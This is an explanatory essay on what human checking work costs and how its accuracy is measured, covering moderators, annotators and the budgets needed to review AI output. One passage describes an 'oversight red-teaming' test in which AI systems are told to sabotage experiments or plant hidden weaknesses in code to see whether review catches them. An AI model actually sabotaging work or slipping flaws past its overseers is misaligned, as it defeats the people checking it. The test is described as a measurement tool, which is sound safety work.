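# The labor economics of verification work and what it implies for AI oversight budgets

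## What checking work costs and how its quality is measured

Verification work is paid human labor spent deciding whether someone else's output is correct or acceptable. The people who do it include content moderators, patent examiners, financial auditors, baggage screeners, food inspectors and programmers who review colleagues' code before it goes into a product. These jobs differ a good deal in pay, training and prestige, but anyone who funds one has to work out how much checking the money will buy and how many errors that checking will catch. Companies that use artificial intelligence now have to do the same, because AI systems can produce code and text faster than people can read them.

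Suppose a clerk at a building firm checks suppliers' invoices against the firm's orders. Each invoice is an item, and the clerk is the reviewer. The firm receives 500 invoices a month, of which 10 are wrong, so the error rate (or prevalence) is 2%. The clerk checks 20 invoices an hour, which is the throughput, and spends ten hours a month on the job. That makes 200 invoices, or 40% coverage. About four of those 200 will be wrong. The clerk spots three of the four, a detection rate of 75% and a miss rate of 25%, and also queries one correct invoice, which is a false alarm. The firm has therefore caught three of its ten errors, or 30%, which is the detection rate multiplied by the coverage. A manager who quotes the 75% for all 500 invoices badly overstates the firm's protection, because that rate applies only to the invoices the clerk checked.

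### The basic accounting

Let N be the number of items, s the share that someone checks, t the hours spent on each, w the hourly cost of a reviewer, p the error rate, and d(t) the detection rate, which depends on the time allowed. Then:

- cost = N · s · t · w
- errors caught = N · s · p · d(t)
- cost per error caught = t · w / (p · d(t))

N and s cancel out of the last line, so coverage affects the total cost and the number of errors caught, but not the cost per error caught, at least when reviewers pick items at random.

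Take 10,000 items of which 1% are wrong. Reviewers at $50 an hour check all of them, spend six minutes on each and detect 70% of the errors. The work takes 1,000 hours and costs $50,000. It catches 70 of the 100 errors, at $714 each, and lets 30 through. Now halve the time to three minutes and suppose that detection falls to 50%. The bill drops to $25,000 and the cost per error caught to $500, but 50 errors get through instead of 30. (Both detection rates are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

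Cost per error caught is a poor target on its own because it favors the quick check even when the slower one is worth the extra money. The slower check catches 20 more errors for an extra $25,000, or $1,250 each. That is worth spending if a missed error does $5,000 of damage. If a missed error does $800 of damage, the three-minute check is the better choice, and at $200 neither check is worth its cost.

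The answer also changes when the number of items grows but the budget doesn't. If 20,000 items arrive and the budget is still $50,000, six-minute checks cover half the items and catch 70 of the 200 errors, while three-minute checks cover every item and catch 100.

Better work makes checking look worse. The next table keeps the six-minute check and its 70% detection rate and varies only the error rate.

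| Error rate | Wrong items in 10,000 | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 350 | $143 |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | $714 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | $7,143 |

The reviewers in the bottom row do the same job as those in the top row, with the same skill, but a finance director who looks only at the last column will want to cut them. Cutting them may be right, unless the few errors that remain are the expensive ones.

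False alarms add to the cost of review because someone has to recheck every item the reviewer flags. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million good items. In the example, 9,900 items are sound, so the same rate yields 99 false alarms alongside the 70 real catches. If each false alarm takes half an hour to clear, the extra cost is $2,475, and the cost per error caught rises to about $750. That is bearable, but if only 0.1% of items contained errors, reviewers would raise about 100 false alarms to catch seven errors.

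The variables t and w are also less simple than the formula suggests. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery through AI, models the cost of checking an item as proportional to its length raised to some power β of at least 1. If β is 1, an item twice as long costs twice as much to check; if β is 1.5, it costs nearly three times as much. This is a stylized model rather than a measurement, but it fits work in which the reviewer has to compare each part with all the others. The paper also includes production costs, so a budget B covers B / (c + v) items, where c is the cost of producing each item and v the cost of verifying it. At $5 per check, a $50,000 budget covers 8,333 items if each costs $1 to produce, 9,980 if each costs one cent, and only 10,000 if production is free.

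As for w, Jarmak points out that a check may need scarce expertise, access to something close to the live system, another team's cooperation, or the authority to run a risky rehearsal. An hourly wage captures little of that.

### Why the detection rate is hard to see

Payroll and work logs show how many hours reviewers worked, what they were paid and how much of the work they checked, but not what share of the errors they caught. When a reviewer approves an item that contains an error, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct approval.

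The number of errors caught does not establish the detection rate either, because it also depends on the error rate. Seventy catches in 10,000 items could mean a 1% error rate and a 70% detection rate, with 30 errors missed, or a 2% error rate and a 35% detection rate, with 130 missed.

An organization can run a review process for years without knowing whether it works. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. An organization can estimate that rate by planting known errors, paying for a second review, or waiting to see what goes wrong.

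### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure the quality of checking is to plant known errors among the items and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%. If they also find 70 real errors, the estimated total is about 100. With 50 planted errors, the margin of error on the detection rate is about 13 percentage points either way. Sample sizes are best discussed with financial audits, which have the most developed rules for them.

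Scientific journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports how often reviewers found major and minor errors and which types they missed. Its data came from a trial that randomized 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ to two kinds of training or a control group. Planting errors has the advantage of showing which kinds reviewers miss, whereas a single figure for d doesn't distinguish a reviewer who misses typing slips from one who misses a flaw that invalidates the paper.

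The estimate carries over to real work only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. Invented errors often stand out from the work around them, which makes reviewers look better than they are, though errors designed to be very hard to find can have the opposite effect. Reviewers who know that errors have been planted may also look harder than usual. The estimate also leaves out any kind of error that nobody has thought of, since it can't be planted.

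Software researchers partly solve this problem by reusing real mistakes. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe two experiments by Briand and colleagues on requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. Briand's team took four documents and put back into each the 15 to 29 defects that had been found during its writing or later in development. These defects are realistic, but they exclude any that nobody noticed.

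For AI, Chan and colleagues propose a version they call oversight red-teaming. Testers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses into code, then measure the share of these attempts that the company's normal oversight catches. Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate. It has to run in a sealed-off copy of the company's workflow, which makes it less realistic and may change how the AI behaves. It also does not show how often an AI system would try such things unprompted.

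### A second review

When two reviewers check the same items independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. Takamatsu and colleagues trace its use in software inspection to work by Eick and colleagues in 1992. If the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ · n₂ / m. For example, if n₁ is 70, n₂ is 60 and m is 42, the estimated total is 100. The first reviewer found 42 of the 60 errors the second reviewer found, so the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is 70%.

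*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that many more defects probably remain when most of those found were each caught by only one inspector, while a large overlap between inspectors' findings suggests that few remain. It also puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors, which is a lot of labor. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method requires separate counts of the errors each inspector found alone and those both found. A firm that logs only each reviewer's total cannot use it.

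The serious weakness is that reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 40 of 100 errors are too subtle for either reviewer to see. Of the other 60, one reviewer finds 48 and the other 45, with 36 in common. The formula then estimates a total of 60 errors, which leaves out the 40 subtle ones and puts the first reviewer's detection rate at 80% when it is actually 48%.

False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high, because a mistaken finding lengthens one reviewer's list but rarely appears on the other's. Takamatsu and colleagues tested this on a computer-checked mathematical proof, for which they had a complete index of which parts use which. A simple text search, with 81.8% of its hits correct, led to an estimate 1.22 times the true number of links between files. When one of the two lists is complete and correct, the formula overestimates by a factor of one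 divided by the share of the other list's entries that are correct, which here is 1/0.818. Anyone who applies the formula to reviewers' findings should first remove the false alarms.

*A behind-the-scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* reports that second reviews take up a significant fraction of all the work at the Immune Epitope Database, whose staff copy experimental results out of published papers. In a sample of 97 papers that had been entered and then reviewed, the second reviewer raised issues with 72. Of the 192 issues, 102 were mistakes in the record and 74 were data that the first person had left out.

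A full second review of the 10,000 items would cost another $50,000, so most organizations will want to recheck only a sample. Jarmak, writing about automated monitors backed by people, recommends rechecking flagged items to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate misses. Misses are harder to estimate because they are rare. The roughly 9,900 items that passed contain 30 missed errors, or three in a thousand. A random sample of 500 would hold one or two, and a second reviewer with the same 70% detection rate might well overlook one of them. To address this, Jarmak recommends including the kinds of item on which the monitor is likely to fail, then reweighting the result to match the real mix.

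### Later outcomes

The remaining method of measuring a check's quality is to wait for failures, such as a collapsed bridge or a crashed program, and then investigate whether the check should have caught the cause. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports a retrospective study of past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. The study found that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the figure describes what a further check would have added. It excludes bugs that never caused an incident, so it is not a detection rate for bugs in general.

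That omission is the method's main flaw, and it nearly always overstates the reviewer's detection rate. If 10 of the 30 missed errors in the worked example surface within a year, the rate appears to be 70 out of 80, or 88%, when it is actually 70%. Research has the same problem. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* notes that studies overturning an earlier finding often go unpublished, and that recent papers have not been around long enough to be refuted.

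Outcomes also arrive late. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) found that corrections took 136 days to appear in *Science*, 232 in *PNAS* and 233 in *Nature*. By then a fast-moving team may have changed its reviewers, its tools and the work under review.

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies track defects in AI-generated work and compare them by how much oversight each piece received. This would be valuable, although they rank it as the most laborious of their measures for tracking oversight. The comparison can also mislead, because managers tend to send the riskiest work to the most careful reviewers, so careful review may appear to be associated with more defects.

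### Scalable oversight and its human hours

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let limited human judgment supervise AI whose work is too plentiful or too hard to check directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses using "our limited oversight budget" more efficiently, for instance by combining a few expensive, accurate judgments with many cheap, imperfect ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes difficulty instead, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes between training a model so that honesty is its best strategy and catching false statements or bad actions while the model is in use. The best-known proposal is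 debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

A method that keeps a person as the judge still takes human hours, so the accounting above applies to it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight to remain too expensive to cover every action of a very powerful model, even if the new techniques work. It describes giving most of the checking to cheaper AI judges, but says these will be less accurate and usually weaker than the systems they oversee.

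Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Reviewers still have to read those lines, however. With an eightfold increase, the worked example has 80,000 items and 800 errors for the same 1,000 reviewer hours. At six minutes per item, the reviewers cover one item in eight and catch 70 errors, under 9% of the total. To cover every item, they would have 45 seconds for each.

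Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this asymmetry, with the cost of automating work falling exponentially while human time limits the cost of verifying it. Their model is theoretical and leaves open how steep the limit is in any given trade. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that human effort can stay roughly constant for routine work with automatic tests, but grows in proportion to the amount of work where a person must review the output. Both kinds of checking apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Takamatsu and colleagues studied, which was written largely by AI and has more than 17 million lines that no human has read in full. Software confirms that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but this doesn't show which parts are essential to the argument. At an illustrative ten lines a minute, a single reading would take about 29,000 hours,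 or some fourteen working years.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight protocols in production. No staffing records therefore show how many hours such methods would need, and for now the better evidence on what people catch, and how quickly, comes from trades that have done checking work for decades.

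## Content moderation: decisions made in seconds

Content moderators decide whether posts, videos and comments may stay on a social media platform. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, cite an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide, some employed by the platforms and others by outsourcing companies. Moderators' targets often leave them less than half a minute for each decision.

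### From the queue to the bonus

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) describes the process at Facebook. When a user or an AI system flagged a post, it joined a queue. A moderator then compared it with the company's rules and either left it up or removed it, and the user could appeal. Some platforms also let moderators de-rank a post, which keeps it online but shows it to fewer people. Moderators who remove a post record which rule it broke, and platforms can use those records to train their automated systems.

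Quality-control reviewers recheck some of a moderator's decisions, and the share they agree with becomes the moderator's accuracy score. Moderators in India had to score at least 95%, according to Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet*.

Moderators' pay can depend on their performance scores. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes the system in Bogotá, where the outsourcing company Teleperformance moderated videos for TikTok. Moderators who met their targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy could earn a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. One man, whom the article calls Álvaro, got through 700 videos in a shift instead of 900 and received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance". He said such a notice ruled out any bonus for that month.

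### Seconds and cents per decision

Most of the workload figures come from moderators' own accounts. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in an Indian study involving the university and IIT Delhi routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Its summary of that research, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, gives a workload of 700 to 1,000 cases per shift in Colombia and Kenya, with 7 to 12 seconds for each.

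| Place and date | Items per shift | Time per item, as reported | Working time divided by items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | about 1,500 | 15–20 seconds | 19 seconds | The University of Queensland |
| Kenya and Colombia, 2024 | 700–1,000 | 7–12 seconds | 29–41 seconds | Equidem |
| Bogotá, 2022 | 900 | about 15 seconds | 28 seconds | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism |

The fourth column assumes an eight-hour shift in Kenya and Colombia, and for Bogotá it uses the seven hours Álvaro works after breaks. In those two rows the average is well above the time moderators say they have. Loading each item, recording the decision and dealing with longer cases may explain the difference, though moderators may also be describing their busiest hours. Some queues move more slowly. One moderator in Bogotá, who handled videos of up to a minute, had a target of 200 to 250 a shift.

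Moderators earn about one cent per decision. Base pay in Bogotá was as low as 1.2 million pesos (£235) a month, or roughly $10 a day. At 900 videos a day, a moderator there earned 1.1 cents per video, or 1.4 cents with the full bonus. The University of Queensland gives no wage for India, but an AI company executive told the Bureau that $1.80 an hour was typical in the global south. At that rate, a moderator who decides 1,500 items in eight hours earns just under a cent for each. These figures cover only wages, not supervisors, software or the contractor's profit. Moderators in Britain earned about £2,000 a month, more than eight times the Colombian base.

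Bonuses make up a larger share of pay in some places than in others. Álvaro's full bonus would have made up 20% of his total pay, though he said he usually earned close to the base salary. Equidem found bonuses of up to 70% of total pay and recommends a cap of 25%.

### How often moderators are wrong

Barrett estimated that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day by multiplying the number of items flagged by the moderators' error rate. Users and AI systems were flagging more than three million items daily, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had written in November 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong. The estimate is rough because it applies a 2018 rate to a later volume and assumes that people reviewed every flagged item. It also combines harmful posts left up with harmless posts removed, so it doesn't measure the detection rate.

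The platforms' recent figures mostly concern wrongful removals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. In its report for the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation systems. For the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026), the company reported removing about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. Social Media Today also quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 had proved correct. If that rate still applied in 2026, more than two million automated removals were wrong. The 99.2% and 97.6% figures may measure different things, so they don't establish that accuracy fell.

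Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its precision, meaning the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. This much lower figure is consistent with the precision figures because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

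Precision does not measure misses. A platform that removed only its hundred most blatantly harmful videos would score close to 100%, however much other harmful material it left up.

Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that rules on users' disputes with platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. It disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up, including 70% for posts that users had reported as hate speech. People are more likely to dispute decisions that look wrong, so these percentages are much higher than the error rate across all decisions would be. In more than 7,000 other cases, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default.

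### Why agreement is not the same as being right

An accuracy score compares one person's judgment with another's. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's precision figure comes from people relabeling a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements, and that these labelers also make mistakes. If a moderator and an auditor both see a joke without the conversation around it, both may take it for abuse, and the wrongful removal then counts as a correct decision.

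Both may also faithfully apply a flawed rule. In 2016, as Barrett recounts, Facebook removed the 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running from an explosion. An auditor who followed the company's rules on nudity and child exploitation could easily have approved that decision. After a public outcry, Facebook restored the picture and made an exception for newsworthy content.

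Even with a perfect auditor, a moderator can score well without catching any violations. If 5% of the items in a queue break the rules, a moderator who approves everything will agree with the auditor 95% of the time, which meets the Indian target.

Changes in how people label content can also change the results. Meta's estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples.

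### What a quota rewards

For their journal article *To let content be or not be*, the Indian researchers Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators and used screen-sharing to watch some of them work. Because of their targets, moderators took the items they could settle quickly and left the more complicated ones.

One audio moderator could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps, but de-ranking took four. To keep up her pace, she skipped items flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations and similar content often stayed at full visibility until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, the extra steps instead led moderators to remove material they could have de-ranked. Another moderator had instructions to clear every word the software highlighted in yellow, and did so without considering the context.

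In a hypothetical queue, 800 easy items take ten seconds each and 200 hard ones take a minute each. In three hours and twenty minutes, a moderator who works through them as they arrive will finish about 600, of which 120 are hard. A moderator who starts with the easy ones will finish 866, of which only 66 are hard. A bonus based on output would reward the second moderator, whose count is 44% higher. If most of the harmful posts are among the hard items, the platform would be paying more to the moderator who catches fewer of them.

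When reviewers choose their own items, the detection rate on finished items will overstate the rate for the rest of the queue. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common this behavior is or how many errors it causes, but the researchers propose two inexpensive remedies, which are to require the same number of steps for every action and to keep separate queues for different kinds of violation.

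### Distress and accuracy

Moderators' health has received more attention than the effect of distress on their decisions. In 2021, Steiger and colleagues described reports of depression, anxiety, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but noted that no scientific study had yet measured how common post-traumatic stress disorder was among moderators. Some moderators found constant accuracy checks as stressful as a quota.

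Illness can't be converted directly into a miss rate, because a moderator who sleeps badly may still make sound decisions, while others may stop looking closely even though they feel fine. The clearest link between illness and judgment in the Bureau's interviews is the case of Claudia, a TikTok moderator in Bogotá with a phobia of videos in which people ate live animals. She would cover her screen and wait ten seconds for the video to pass. At the 15 seconds per video that Álvaro reported, this would leave her five seconds of footage to judge. Difficult videos may instead need closer viewing. Steiger and colleagues quote an account of moderators who have to pause, rewind and zoom in to see what is happening.

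Neither account includes a count of errors. A platform could get one by planting known violations in the queue before and after a run of graphic material.

### The case for quotas and outsourcing

Outsourcing saves platforms a lot of money and lets them hire quickly without worrying about layoffs if demand falls. Barrett, who wants platforms to employ their moderators directly and double their number, accepts both points and does not consider outsourcing harmful in itself if workers receive fair pay and humane treatment. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025), Meta says its contracts require counseling and pay above the local industry standard, and Teleperformance says its base pay for moderators in Ghana is more than double the minimum wage, but lawyers who visited the Ghanaian workers called the conditions the worst they had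 seen in six years.

Volume is the best argument for quotas. One extra minute on each of Facebook's three million daily items would take 50,000 more hours a day, or 6,250 eight-hour shifts. In 2020 the company had about 15,000 moderators for Facebook and Instagram. At $1.80 an hour, the extra wages would be $90,000 a day, or about $33 million a year, and several times that in a richer country. Without more staff, longer checks mean a longer queue, and a harmful video can collect views while it waits.

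This argument works best for items that a moderator can judge at a glance. It is much weaker for threats phrased as jokes or posts in local slang. A target that counts every item equally gives moderators no reason to spend longer on these posts.

### The move to AI

By late 2026 the largest platforms were handing much of this work to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also said it would rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

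The *Financial Times* reported in June that Meta was speeding up its shift from human reviewers to AI. According to Hutchinson's summary of the report in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), AI was handling 50% of review tasks, and Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits the 90% to specific content formats, so the plan is narrower than Hutchinson's headline suggests. A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that the switch could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Savings that large imply that human review costs Meta far more than a cent per decision.

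At TikTok, the number of moderators covering the EU fell by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the report for the first half of 2026, although the latest figure was 64 higher than the one before. Other cuts followed a similar course:

- In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, as Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, recounts.
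- In July 2026 it cut trust and safety jobs in a global round of layoffs, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
- In August it announced 250 layoffs and the closure of its Nashville office, which affected moderation staff, as Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, reports.

Dan Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok and Meta moved some of the work elsewhere while cutting hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain, so AI may not explain every lost job.

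TikTok told Elton's magazine that automated systems accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. Such percentages exaggerate how much human work automation has replaced, because they omit the items that moderators review and leave up. In the EU figures, people were involved in about 6 million of the 104 million removals, or around 13 per moderator per working day. If those moderators review hundreds of items a day, as moderators elsewhere do, they leave most of them up.

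Meta's results so far favor the AI systems. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to its use of language models. Precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today, to around 92%, though this average includes decisions by people as well as software.

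Meta ran these tests and measurements itself. It also said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure how common harmful content is, so the nudity figures for 2025 and 2026 may rest on different methods. Automation can also spread a single fault across a whole platform. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled Meta's false alarms.

Meta intends to keep people for its riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Those cases need more than 20 seconds each, so the cost per human decision is likely to rise even as the number of moderators falls.

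## Data annotation: pay, time limits and repeated labels

AI developers also pay directly for judgments like the ones moderators make. Data annotators supply them, usually working through contractors or online platforms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, describes the range of jobs. Some annotators label text and images for a model to learn from. Kirn Gill II, who works for the contractor Telus, ranks two versions of Google's search results shown side by side. Others rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators also write example answers for the AI to imitate, or try to get it to give bad ones.

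At the expensive end of data annotation, professionals write tasks from their own fields and grade the results. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, offers a test of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys wrote in 24 practice areas.

Grading an AI answer is verification work. Labeling a photograph is less clearly so, because there is no earlier output to check, but in both cases the buyer needs to know whether paying more will reduce errors.

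### Does higher pay buy accuracy?

An experiment published in 2009 by the researchers Winter Mason and Duncan Watts suggested that higher pay does not make work more accurate. According to a Penn Gazette report on a lecture by Watts, they paid people online to reorder jumbled traffic-camera images taken two seconds apart, which is hard when the traffic is slow. Without telling the participants, they assigned each one to one of three pay grades and a level of difficulty. They also promised a bonus for accurate work. The amount of work people did rose steadily with their pay, but accuracy did not measurably improve, and people who did the task badly just did more of it.

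Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else. The form of payment did matter, since a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

For a buyer, this would mean that paying a higher rate gets the job done sooner but leaves just as many errors. If the pay per item doubles and the detection rate stays the same, the cost per error caught also doubles.

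Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different answer with a task much closer to checking. They planted 20 typos in an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find them. The base pay was 50 cents. One randomly chosen group got another dollar regardless of how many typos they found, and another got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. A control group heard nothing about a bonus.

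Both bonus groups found an average of 1.3 more typos per worker than the control group, which raised the detection rate by 6.5 percentage points. The unconditional one-dollar bonus brought the cost per worker to $1.50, while the conditional one brought it to only 97 cents because many workers missed the target. Each extra typo found therefore cost 77 cents with the unconditional bonus and 36 cents with the conditional one.

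The size of the bonus mattered. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus did little or nothing, while each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. Small bonuses may explain some of the earlier disappointing results, including those in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), by Shaw, Horton and Chen. The paper compared fourteen ways of motivating workers and found little variation in quality, but its bonuses for good work were only three cents on a base of 30. Two of the schemes still stood out, each adding almost half a correct answer to a control average of 2.08, according to the result quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One of the two docked workers' pay when they disagreed with others, which is risky if the others may be wrong.

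Workers also found more typos when they were unsure how many they needed to find. Ho and colleagues told one group to find at least five typos to earn the bonus, and another to find 25% of the typos other workers had found. The article contained 20 typos, so the second group needed five at most, yet it found 1.9 more on average than the first. Among workers with no bonus, promising payment to anyone who found at least one typo reduced the number found by 1.5. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work and refuse to pay for it, so workers treat even a fixed fee as something they might lose.

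Ho and colleagues turn this into a model in which a worker picks the level of quality q that maximizes

U(q) = f · A(q) + b · R(q) − c(q)

where f is the fixed fee, b the bonus, A and R the worker's own estimates of the chances of getting each, and c the cost of the effort. Say careful work costs a worker 30 cents more in effort than sloppy work, and raises the chance of getting a 50-cent fee from 90% to 98%. That is worth four cents, so the worker does a sloppy job. Now add a $1 bonus, with a 70% chance of earning it by careful work and 20% by sloppy work. Care is now worth 54 cents and the worker takes the trouble. With a five-cent bonus it would be worth 6.5 cents, and nothing would change. (The numbers are invented; the reasoning is theirs.)

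Bonuses did not improve accuracy on two other tasks. Workers transcribing handwriting got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little to improve. Those transcribing heavily accented speech got only 75.4% right, but a bonus didn't help, apparently because they could not make out the words however hard they tried. People who took longer did no better on either task, but in proofreading each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. At the $6 an hour the researchers aimed to pay, that comes to about 24 cents per extra typo if the extra time caused the improvement, though careful people may simply be slower.

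They advise running a small pilot at a fixed rate and comparing time with quality. If slower workers are no more accurate, a bonus will probably be wasted.

Ho and colleagues tested different base rates on a task that involved spotting differences between images. They showed each worker only one rate, because otherwise most people would have picked the better-paid version. That was the right design for studying effort, but it deliberately ruled out another way that pay might improve accuracy, which is by attracting different people. A buyer who advertises $150 an hour is hoping for that effect. For work like the accented speech, where accuracy is limited by ability, hiring someone else may be the only thing that helps.

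### What experts cost

The median advertised rate for AI training work across 49 platforms was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, according to the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). The median for coding work was $60 an hour (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Coding Jobs*, 2026).

Professional fields can pay far more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised pay of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents. Different mixes of professions might explain part of that gap, but even for finance and accounting alone, across all countries, the medians were $180 at Surge AI and $18 at Volga Partners.

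In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings paying from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, with an average of $86. Mercor now reports an average of $90 and says it pays out more than $4 million a day, which would buy about 44,000 hours of work at that rate. Its *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) puts the national average for AI trainers at $31 an hour. Checking other people's labels doesn't necessarily pay more. One Mercor listing, *Data Annotator* (2026), offered $40 to $45 an hour for both labeling and auditing other annotators' work.

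The developer pays more than the annotator receives. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that rate, an hour that earns an expert $90 would cost the developer about $129 to $150.

Annotators often earn less than the advertised rate because platforms don't pay for all of their time. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 53% of workers said they weren't paid for time spent on qualifying tests, and 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks. Only 30% said they were paid for such gaps. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435. With three unpaid hours a week, the real rate would be $13.59 an hour, and with eight it would be $11.76.

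None of these rates shows how accurate the experts are, and an expert's knowledge may go unused. A business expert who used to work for the platform Outlier told the survey's researchers that someone without that expertise had marked them down. Managers preferred volume to a proper appeal. A biologist with a PhD reported doing the same tasks as colleagues without advanced degrees. An AI developer that pays extra for workers with doctorates and then gives them generalist work wastes most of the extra pay.

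### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

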